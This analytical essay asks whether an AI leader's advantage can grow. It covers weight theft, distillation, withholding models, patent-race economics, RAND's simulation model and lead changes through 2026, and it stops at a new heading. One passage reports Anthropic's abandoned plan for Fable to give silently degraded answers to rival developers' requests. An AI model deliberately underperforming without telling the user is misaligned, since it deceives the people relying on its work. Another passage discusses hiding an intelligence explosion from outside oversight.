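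Copying a model's files can be quick. A trillion-parameter model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in a little over two hours, unless the developer's security stopped it. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Many people already had access to those weights, and getting into a leading developer's systems would be much harder.

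Stolen weights don't include the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments, all of which help in building the next model. The thief also needs chips to run the stolen model. In the standard model of research, a thief with equally good AI but a tenth of the leader's chips does research about a third as fast if λ is 0.5. Suppose the two are level on the day of the theft, and the leader's software then doubles in efficiency every month and the thief's every three months. After three months, the leader's software is four times as efficient as the thief's and the thief is two months behind, so it would have to keep stealing to stay level.

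### If research ran ten times as fast

When research speeds up, the same delay in copying leaves a follower further behind. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months today, and every 18 days once research runs ten times as fast. If a follower can only reproduce what the leader had when copying began, the leader's advantage depends on how long the copying takes.

| Time the follower needs to copy | Leader's advantage at today's pace | Leader's advantage at ten times the pace |
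|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 days | 1.01 times | 1.1 times |

Hiring the leader's staff would be among the slowest ways to copy it. If research sped up tenfold, people still couldn't resign, move and learn a new employer's systems ten times as fast, and much of what they knew would be out of date when they arrived. A follower's AI could read a paper and test its ideas within days, but only after people at the leading company had decided to publish it.

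AI could also leave followers with fewer people worth hiring from the leader. According to Wu's summary of Bostrom, AI workers whose goals match those of their project have no reason to betray it, unlike human employees. If AI does most of the leader's research, fewer people will understand the details well enough to take them to a rival. But if the researchers are all copies of one model, anyone who steals its weights gets the entire research staff and can run as many copies as their chips allow.

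Faster AI would speed up only part of distillation. MiniMax needed a day to redirect its questions, and the training that follows could get shorter. But the follower can't begin until it has access to the leader's model. If the leader uses its best model privately for a month before releasing it, the follower starts a month later. At ten times today's pace, the leader's software would become about three times as efficient in that month.

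Recent history offers a limited test of whether followers can keep up. Progress on Epoch's index became almost twice as fast in 2024, yet open models have stayed about three or four months behind on Epoch's generous test. Followers must therefore have sped up too, through copying, their own research or both. But they could still use most of the leaders' best models soon after release, and progress sped up by much less than tenfold. If research ran ten times as fast, copying would also have to become ten times as fast to keep the leader's advantage from growing. Of the routes described here, only stealing weights is already so fast that it would hardly need to speed up.

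## Will the leader keep its best AI for its own research?

A follower can use the leader's model only if the leader sells it or gives it away, or if the follower steals it. Whitfill's example depends on a sale, because the follower buys GPT-8 instead of developing it and then has it build GPT-9.

For this to work, OpenAI has to sell GPT-8 itself, and enough of it to run a research programme. OpenAI also has to let customers use it to build rivals, or be unable to stop them. GPT-8 has to do nearly all the research, because the follower doesn't have OpenAI's staff or their experience. The follower also needs enough chips to train GPT-9.

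Even then, the follower has only matched the leader's research tools. If OpenAI uses GPT-8 for three months before selling it, and each company needs six months to build GPT-9, OpenAI still finishes three months ahead. To overtake, the follower has to work faster, perhaps by buying more chips with the money it saved on GPT-7 and GPT-8. Whitfill's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a lead to stop growing than to expect it to change hands.

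Most people who replied to Whitfill expected OpenAI to keep its best model for itself or restrict what customers could do with it.

### What a leader gains and loses by withholding

Sales pay for chips and reassure investors, and users reveal where a model fails. But serving customers takes chips away from research. Suppose a developer uses half its chips for customers and half for research. If it stopped selling, it could double its research computing power, which in the standard model makes research 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. It would also lose the income that buys next year's chips. Keeping its best AI for its own research therefore makes most sense when chips are so scarce that extra money can't buy many more of them soon.

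The research advantage a developer gains by withholding its best model depends on how much the model speeds up research. Suppose that, compared with working without AI, the developer's new model doubles its research speed, and the best model a rival can use makes the rival 1.5 times as fast. In three months, the developer does what would take six months without AI, and the rival does four and a half months' worth. If the speed-ups are 10 and 4 times instead, the developer does 30 months' worth and the rival does 12.

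Holding back a model doesn't help a developer if another company sells an equally good one. The follower would buy that model instead, and the developer would lose customers without slowing anyone down.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that close competition could also encourage companies to keep their best models for themselves. A company with a long lead can charge a high price for access to its best model, but when several companies are nearly level, that price falls and the profit moves to products built with the models. A company with a narrow lead, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, might then do best to keep its newest model and use it to build software that competitors can't match. This would probably destroy its income from selling access, just as both are preparing to go public. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, rejected the idea, saying he wanted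 to put the technology "in everyone's hands".

When the leader has close rivals, it gives up less revenue by keeping its best AI to itself, because selling access earns less, but withholding is also less effective. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the rivals' models are as good as the leader's or slightly worse.

The online post *Model access for third-parties*, written in mid-2026, gives perhaps a 10% chance that the current generation of models is the last one anyone can buy. Its author also thinks it more likely than not that companies will not widely sell an AI researcher better than any human until they have built AI far beyond human ability. A commenter asked how companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models, and the author replied that they could find more customers for existing models, show newer ones privately to investors, or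 get money from the government. Another commenter suggested that companies compromise by continuing to make their public models better and cheaper while keeping the largest new model for themselves.

### Releases in 2026

Anthropic decided in April not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. On 14 April OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with strong hacking abilities, available only to vetted users. *Release tension* notes that restricting access to a model also makes it harder to steal, so a precaution against hacking can protect a developer's lead.

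In June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had filters on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was only for vetted partners. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. That month OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first. OpenAI had classed it as its first model to reach its critical level of cyber risk. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon.

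Governments can delay a release too. Soon after the June launch, American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, and the government lifted the controls after 19 days, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) points out that such delays could slow American companies but not Chinese ones. A developer whose release is delayed loses revenue but can still use the model, while followers wait longer for access to it.

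The companies gave cyber risk as their main reason for holding the models back, but they also benefited from having the models to themselves. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn’t generally available" and saying it had brought some of the company's plans forward by six months. His remark is weak evidence about research, because the plans were for products and he was promoting the model at the time.

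METR's November report on Anthropic provides better evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October, so by the time of the report it had had Model 2 for at least three months. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People may exaggerate such gains, but if they exaggerated by the same factor both times, the newer model doubled their output compared with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released to its partners.

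*Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. The post uses figures from the AI Futures Project to show how much more a fixed delay could matter later.

| Forecast date | Research speed-up from the newest internal model | Speed-up from a model three months older | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 |
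| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 |

These figures assume a full intelligence explosion, and the forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. According to the post, the figures exaggerate the disadvantage for outsiders such as safety researchers, whose work AI speeds up less. That caveat doesn't apply to a rival developer, since it does AI research. But a rival can also use its own models, so it falls this far behind only if its own models are no better than the ones it can buy.

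### Forbidding customers to build rivals

Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company began enforcing this ban with software starting with Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes programs called classifiers that screen for requests that would help build a leading language model. These include requests for help with the main stage of training, software that spreads training across many chips, and the design of AI chips.

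Anthropic first planned for Fable to give worse answers to such requests without telling the user. AI researchers objected so strongly that Anthropic changed the policy within two days. Fable now passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user, or refuses it if it comes through the programming interface. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous AI with weaker safeguards. The restriction also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

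Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, said Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own work with Anthropic's latest model. Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports that developers there buy it through resellers for as little as a tenth of the list price. Using a reseller can hide a developer's identity but doesn't avoid the classifiers, which examine the requests themselves.

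Chan may be too confident. Anthropic designed the filters to leave most AI development alone, and a follower can still give Fable the ordinary programming that makes up much of AI research. The follower could also take the blocked tasks to another company's model. Broader filters would stop more of this work but annoy more customers. At launch, Fable's safety filters were already so sensitive that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model.

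Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, thinks Anthropic has the restriction backwards. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, he argues that a company that wants to slow self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He says the frontier then wouldn't advance, by definition. But it might, because a follower with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, as in Whitfill's example. Howard's plan would work only if each new leader also stopped using its best model for research. His other point, that Anthropic's policy increases the imbalance of power between it and everyone else, doesn't depend on whether the plan would work.

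Anthropic is unlikely to accept such a plan. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the company has said it won't pause alone, because the "least cautious" could catch up unless any slowdown is coordinated worldwide.

### What outsiders can't see

Public rankings compare models on the day people can test them. A developer that is three months ahead of a rival but holds its models back for five months will look two months behind if the rival releases immediately.

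Holding models back can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a developer's internal models gain 15 points a year on Epoch's index and it releases one every four months, so each release raises its public score by five points. If internal progress becomes four times as fast and the release schedule stays the same, each release adds 20 points, more than a year's progress at the old rate. The public would see a jump, even though the developer's staff had watched the score rise gradually.

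People might also miss an acceleration that is visible in the released models. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball imagines a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, and who may not notice the difference because both are so fast. Ball expects AI research to be automated almost entirely out of public view.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. In June Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Epoch's public index was still rising at about its usual rate in September. But METR, which had seen internal results, dates the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace to October 2025. The comparison is imperfect because METR looked only at Anthropic, using the company's own version of the index, while Epoch tracks the best public model from any company.

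### Could a developer hide an intelligence explosion?

A developer might have good reasons to try to keep its best AI for its own research. If others knew about the AI, rivals would probably race harder, spies would have more reason to steal the developer's models, and its government might take over the developer or shut it down. Governments might also want secrecy for military reasons.

AI workers would make a secret easier to keep. A developer can monitor everything they do and erase their memories, and a few trusted people could direct thousands of copies. The developer could build the necessary data centres before the explosion started, and from outside they would look much like data centres that serve customers.

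Money is one obstacle, because a company that hides its best AI has less to show investors. It could still earn something by selling weaker models, or by using its best one privately in a business such as finance. Secrecy might also be hard to maintain, because foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out and employees could warn the public. Without internal documents or records of the AI's work, those employees might struggle to convince anyone, since AI companies often make extraordinary claims about their products.

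A completely secret intelligence explosion seems unlikely for now, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic let METR's researchers in. A company could much more easily hide the size of its lead, as the evidence missing from METR's published report suggests.

Existing rules give outsiders only limited help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules the company follows. The Californian law requires large developers to send state officials a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials could learn of a danger from such a summary without the public learning which company has the best AI.

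Outside testers also sometimes need to test a model without its filters. A METR employee, commenting on *Model access for third-parties*, said that always having to test Fable with its filters on would make it much harder to measure the model's ability to do AI research. Another commenter noted that OpenAI had given METR access to GPT-5.6 without such restrictions before release.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* calls for more oversight of internal models without exposing them to rivals or hackers. Confidential reports to a regulator would fit that aim better than publication, because followers can learn a lot just from hearing that a method works.

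## Do investment and computing power make a lead grow?

A developer that keeps its best AI for its own research gives up income that could pay for more chips. If income buys chips, chips improve the AI, and better AI earns more income, a leader might extend its lead just by reinvesting. But a follower that fears falling further behind may spend more than a leader that feels safe. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980 using models of patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery gets most of the reward.

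### Who tries harder?

Suppose a patent is worth $10 billion and each of two firms would have to spend $6 billion to finish the race. A firm without a rival makes $4 billion. Two evenly matched firms each win half the time, so each loses $1 billion on average, and one of them would do better to quit.

In the first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on how long it has been doing research, so the firm that started first always has the better chance. If both carry on, the leader is also the first to reach the point at which finishing is worth the money even with a rival still in the race. From then on the leader won't quit, and the follower would lose money by staying. The follower expects this, so it quits at the start, even if it is only a day behind and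 almost as likely to win.

That result holds only if the follower can never overtake the leader. In the second model, research has two stages, and the first ends with a preliminary discovery that a firm can make early by luck. A follower that makes it first takes the lead, and the old leader may then quit. Depending on the costs, the follower may still give up at once, compete for a limited time, or compete to the end unless the leader makes the preliminary discovery early.

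In the third model, progress doesn't depend on luck, but a firm sees its rival's move only after each period ends. In each period, a firm can advance one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. Firms that are level near the finish both advance two steps per period.

When the gap is one step, each firm has to be unpredictable. Suppose the prize is $10 billion, an ordinary step costs $0.5 billion and a sprint costs $2 billion. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the follower knew the leader would take the ordinary step, it would sprint and tie. If it knew the leader would sprint, it would quit, and the leader would have wasted money on sprinting. With these numbers, the leader sprints 60% of the time, while the follower sprints 30% of the time and otherwise quits.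 The follower wins about 6% of these races. As the delay before firms see each other's work gets shorter, the follower quits at smaller gaps, until any lead at all makes it quit.

AI research involves both luck and secrecy, so this theory gives followers some reason to stay in the race. A follower that hides its internal models also makes it harder for the leader to notice in time that it is about to be overtaken. In these economic models, the follower quits only because the market can't support two firms, but AI developers earn money from each model they release, and the market currently supports several of them. That could change if training the next model became so expensive that two companies couldn't both earn back the cost.

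Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that the gap between two competing firms tends to grow or shrink, whichever gives the two firms the larger combined payoff, counting their profits minus the cost of their efforts.

Whether a lead grows depends partly on the profits at stake. Suppose two level firms each earn $4 billion a year, but if one pulled far ahead, it would earn $10 billion and the other $1 billion. A firm with a slight lead then has $6 billion to gain by pulling away, while its rival has only $3 billion to lose, so the leader tries harder and the gap grows. If a dominant firm would earn only $6 billion, the leader has $2 billion to gain and the follower still has $3 billion to lose, so the follower tries harder.

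If both firms can reduce their effort once the gap is wide, the saving gives them an incentive to let it widen. But Budd and colleagues also found in simulations that the pattern of effort and the path of the competition can sustain each other, so the follower may work harder than the leader even when every other effect favours the leader.

AI developers that are nearly level push down the price of access to their models, so their combined profits are probably higher when one is well ahead. By this reasoning, the leader has more to gain from extra spending than the follower. But profit isn't the only motive, since a government that wants its own AI may keep supporting a follower that loses money.

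Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, assume that a follower must catch up with the latest technology before it can compete for the lead. In their model, firms that are level earn little because they compete so closely, which gives each a strong reason to innovate and pull ahead. Tougher competition therefore almost always speeds up growth, even though it also reduces what an innovator can earn.

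Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation nearly always speeds up growth, because it brings firms level more often, while too much slows growth down. This fits an AI developer whose rivals distil its models. The developer has a reason to keep improving its models if rivals need months to catch up, but if they could copy each advance within days, it might earn too little from the advance to cover its cost.

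### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

A firm in a patent race can usually pay for any research that it expects to be profitable. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, models two blocs of countries at a time when AI can replace human workers completely. In his model, the leader's extra income also lets it build more hardware than its rival. He tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI technology is, how widely they deploy it in the economy, and how much hardware they have to run it on. He measures each as a log gap, which is zero when the two blocs are level.

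yearly change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × hardware shortfall

yearly change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The letters λ and β have different meanings here from those in the standard model of research. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A gap grows if its λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative, as knowledge spreads and the follower builds its own hardware. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much better technology helps it use AI more widely. μ measures how much of an income advantage turns into extra hardware.

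The hardware shortfall is the deployment gap minus the hardware gap, or zero if there is enough hardware. When hardware is short, the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation. The income gap depends on the technology and deployment gaps, and on how quickly investors put money into the more productive bloc.

The leader can keep pulling away in three ways after its head start has faded. The simplest is a positive λx, which means better AI technology helps the leader improve its technology faster. Sytsma uses this to represent an intelligence explosion.

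The leader can also pull away through deployment, even if knowledge spreads to the follower. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.15, so that each gap would halve in a little under five years if nothing else affected it. Let β be 0.2 and ρ be 0.4. A deployment gap of 1 can then sustain a technology gap of 0.2 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.3. A technology gap of that size can sustain a deployment gap of 1.3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or about 3.6. That is more than the gap of 1 at the start, so both gaps keep growing. In general this happens when:

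β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β × ρ is 0.08, well above the 0.0225 on the other side. But if hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI just because its AI has improved. It has to earn more, buy hardware with the extra income, and learn from running more AI. The gap then grows if:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

If λh is also −0.15 and μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap closes. Sytsma uses these values in an example of a stable gap. A hardware shortage can therefore help a follower enough to close a gap that would grow between the same two blocs if hardware were plentiful. If the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware, the left side would be 0.02 and the right side 0.0075, and the gap would grow again.

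### What the simulations found

Most of these values are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He counted how often the gap eventually closes and how often the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The table gives his results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment responds | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100 times | Income gap reaches 100 times |
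|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly affects how often the gap closes. This is because, in the equations, the strength of the feedback determines whether a gap closes, and the head start sets only its initial size. Slow investment delays the widening but doesn't prevent it.

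The 100-fold gap occurred in 2,024 runs, and 96% of those had a positive λx. They took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In nearly all the others, the leader widened its lead that far by reinvesting in hardware. Only two runs reached the gap through the deployment loop alone, because a leader that deploys AI more and more widely usually runs short of hardware before the gap grows that large.

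In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below a factor of 100, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. Sytsma classes these runs as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap is still growing. Few governments would regard a rival that is 30% richer as impossible to catch, and 20 years is a long time for the model's parameters to stay fixed.

He also tested whether the follower could stop the leader by interfering once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing power and supply chains and slows its research. At its strongest, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but only 11.5% of the cases with it. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented the gap in 19.3% and 0.8% of these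 cases, respectively.

### How much do the assumptions decide?

Sytsma draws λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5% of draws. With the ranges he chose for the other values, the gap always grows when λx is positive, so his choice of ranges guaranteed that it would grow in more than three fifths of the runs. The gap closed in more than half of the remaining runs. If he had drawn λx between −0.30 and 0.30, the gap would have closed in about 28% of all runs instead of 21%.

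The 96% also depends on that choice. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs must have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (more than three quarters) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, 82 (about one in 18) did. The difference between these two rates is more informative than the 96%, and suggests that reinvestment can produce an extreme gap without self-improving AI, but rarely within 20 years.

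The upper limit of 0.50 also has a problem. Sytsma assumes that once the leader's research is automated, its software improves four times as fast as the follower's. If the follower keeps to today's pace, the log gap widens by 4.2 a year. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage remains after copying. That leaves 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50.

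But this figure is added to the log gap every year, whatever the gap's size, whereas in the equation λx multiplies the gap. If the leader's technology starts 28% better than the follower's (a log gap of 0.25) and nothing else affects the gap, the two readings give very different ratios of the leader's technology to the follower's over time.

| Years later | 0.5 added to the log gap each year | Log gap multiplied, with λx = 0.5 |
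|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 21 |
| 10 | 190 | 13 million billion |

Correcting this wouldn't necessarily make 100-fold gaps rarer, since adding 0.5 a year to the log gap also produces one within nine years. But an added amount belongs with φ, the head start, and spillovers can balance it so that the gap settles at some size, whereas a positive multiplier makes even a small initial gap grow without limit. To justify a multiplier, Sytsma would need evidence that a leader with twice the log gap pulls away twice as fast, and the estimates he uses don't provide it.

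The weak effect of denial on self-reinforcing technology depends on a similar choice. The strongest version of the policy subtracts 0.06 from λx, which makes λx negative only if it started below 0.06, as it did in 12% of the positive draws. The policy failed in 88.5% of the positive draws at least partly because Sytsma made this reduction so small, when λx can be as high as 0.50. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would presumably do much better, but it is unclear whether any real policy could do that.

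Sytsma also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it starts early and far fewer if it starts late. They support it less for the other cases, where strong denial works about equally well at a range of early starting points and, at a fivefold income gap, prevents three times as many extreme gaps as weak denial.

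It is also unclear how a follower would carry out such a policy. Restricting a rival's chips is easiest for a country that controls the supply, and so far the United States has done this to China while in the lead. A follower would need some control over the leader's supply chain, and having that control is an assumption of the model.

Sytsma acknowledges that the model also leaves out trade in goods between the blocs, alliances and loss of control over AI, and that its feedbacks keep the same strength however wide the gap becomes. He notes that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, the gap could become very large but then stabilize instead of growing forever. He also tried a version in which AI can't fully replace people, and found that one bloc could still gain a decisive advantage. He presents the results as a study of mechanisms, not a forecast, and the percentages are best read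 that way.

### Software alone, or chips as well?

In Sytsma's model, hardware is a single quantity that a bloc can build with its own money. In reality, the companies that write AI software, design chips and run chip factories are mostly different companies in different countries. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds that if AI took over each kind of work in turn, each stage would favour different actors.

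The first loop is in software. In the second, AI also takes over the chip research that companies such as Nvidia, Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML do now. In the third, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and produce the chips. Forethought expects automation in that order, because software work is entirely virtual and AI developers have all the data on how they do that work. Chip research depends more on the unwritten knowledge of individual specialists and on physical experiments, and robotics has been slow to improve.

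| What AI automates | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a model | 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| Software and chip research | Many months, to make the new chips | 75% | The same owners, with chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
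| Software, chip research and chip production | Years, to build factories | 90% | All of these, plus owners of mines, power plants and factories, including in China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are Forethought's rough estimates. They assume that AI already does all the work in question and that regulation or conflict doesn't slow the work down. A software explosion is the least certain of the three but the most dangerous for followers. It could happen within months, on chips the leader already owns, and Forethought thinks it could concentrate power in one country or even one company. An explosion that needs new factories would take longer and involve many countries, any of which could withhold something the leader needs.

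A lead in software might therefore not survive into the later stages. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, long before AI and robots have transformed chip production. Followers could catch up in software during the lull, and the advantage would shift to whoever could build factories and power plants fastest. Forethought thinks China and Saudi Arabia might do well then because they can expand industry quickly. In a "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold. AI is then good enough to shorten chip-making delays before software progress slows noticeably, so the original leader has a much better chance of staying ahead.

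How large a lead can grow depends heavily on how much software can improve, and estimates of that are very uncertain. Forethought guesses that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits. Better chip technology might add another factor of a million, and making more chips might add a further factor of 100,000 if they ran on energy captured on Earth. At the top of Sytsma's range for λx, the gap between the two blocs' technology alone would pass a factor of a trillion within ten years. His model has no physical limits, so the largest gaps it produces are probably impossible.

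The chip industry also weakens the link between a leader's income and its lead in hardware. When the leader buys chips, much of the money goes to suppliers, who use it to expand. They can then sell more chips to the follower too, unless export controls or long-term contracts prevent it. To keep the whole benefit, the leader would have to buy up the new supply in advance or make its own chips.

### Is the money concentrating?

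Revenue has grown quickly at both leading developers. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put it near $70 billion in late September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July.

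The latest figures for both companies come from anonymous sources. In August, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* had put OpenAI's run rate only a little above $40 billion, so either its revenue jumped within weeks or the reports measure different things. The figures are too rough to show which company earns more, but they don't suggest that either is far ahead.

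Spending on data centres is larger and involves different companies. After first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The 2026 figure is about 0.7% of world output, near the bottom of the 0.3% to 10% range that Sytsma used to set μ.

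No company dominates this spending. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Alphabet's plan was $195 billion to $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. Each amount is less than a third of the four companies' total.

Computing power by developer is much harder to measure, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs and nobody publishes a full account of who uses which chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a partial picture. In September, the largest operating data center was Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. Musk's xAI, which is not one of the two leaders, built it.

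A small group of American companies controls most of the money and chips, but there is no sign that one developer among them is pulling away. The companies with the best models are not the ones that spend most on data centres. Forethought expects the advantage in a software explosion to go to whoever has both the best algorithms and the most chips. At present, having both would take a partnership, or a developer such as Google catching up in models.

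Followers can also get money from outside AI, unlike the follower in Sytsma's reinvestment loop. Meta pays for its data centres largely from advertising, and investors will fund a developer long before it makes a profit. Even a leader with plenty of income can't turn it into computing power straight away. Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for growth of ten times a year, but Amodei said that its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, as Clubic reported in May.

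## How often has the lead changed hands, and what changed it?

With money and chips spread across several companies, the lead has changed hands often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 lead changes by June 2026. The median leader over that period stayed in first place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

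According to Epoch AI's table of record holders, OpenAI overtook one of its own models in eight of those 17 changes. In the other nine, one company overtook another.

| Took the lead | Company and model | Days until another company led | Points above the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 352 | – |
| February 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 40 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo | 72 | 1.1 |
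| June 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | 200 | 6.6 |
| March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | 216 | 2.4 |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 86 | 0.8 |

OpenAI led for about 80% of this period and Google for only 39 days in total, so the companies' positions were more stable than the seven-week figure suggests.

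OpenAI regained first place in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the tenth change between companies. Anthropic took the record back with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). That makes at least 11 changes, though Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12. Google may have held the record briefly between OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

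OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. By 17 November, it and Fable 5.2 were the top two models on Epoch's index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If OpenAI's model is ahead, the lead has changed hands one more time.

Some of these changes are very doubtful. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and without that change OpenAI's first spell at the top would have lasted 15 months. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point when ProPakistani reported its record in June, but in another edition of Epoch AI's scores GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0. Without these two cases, the lead passed between companies six times by September 2026 instead of ten.

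### How much time is a point worth?

At 15 points a year, the field gains one point in about 24 days and two points in about seven weeks. A typical new record was also about two points above the last one, so the seven-week median is roughly the time the field takes to improve by one typical record. The median depends on how often companies release models as well as on how closely matched they are.

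Converting points to time assumes that the follower will advance at the average pace, but it may advance much faster. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company, which is six months of progress at that pace. Google overtook it after three and a half months. At the end of April 2026, OpenAI was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic, or more than four and a half months, and Anthropic drew level in six weeks.

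Google caught up quickly because it had adopted the same new training method. Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but had decided not to release it to the public. A company that looks months behind may therefore need only weeks to take the lead.

### Has the gap grown as AI does more of the research?

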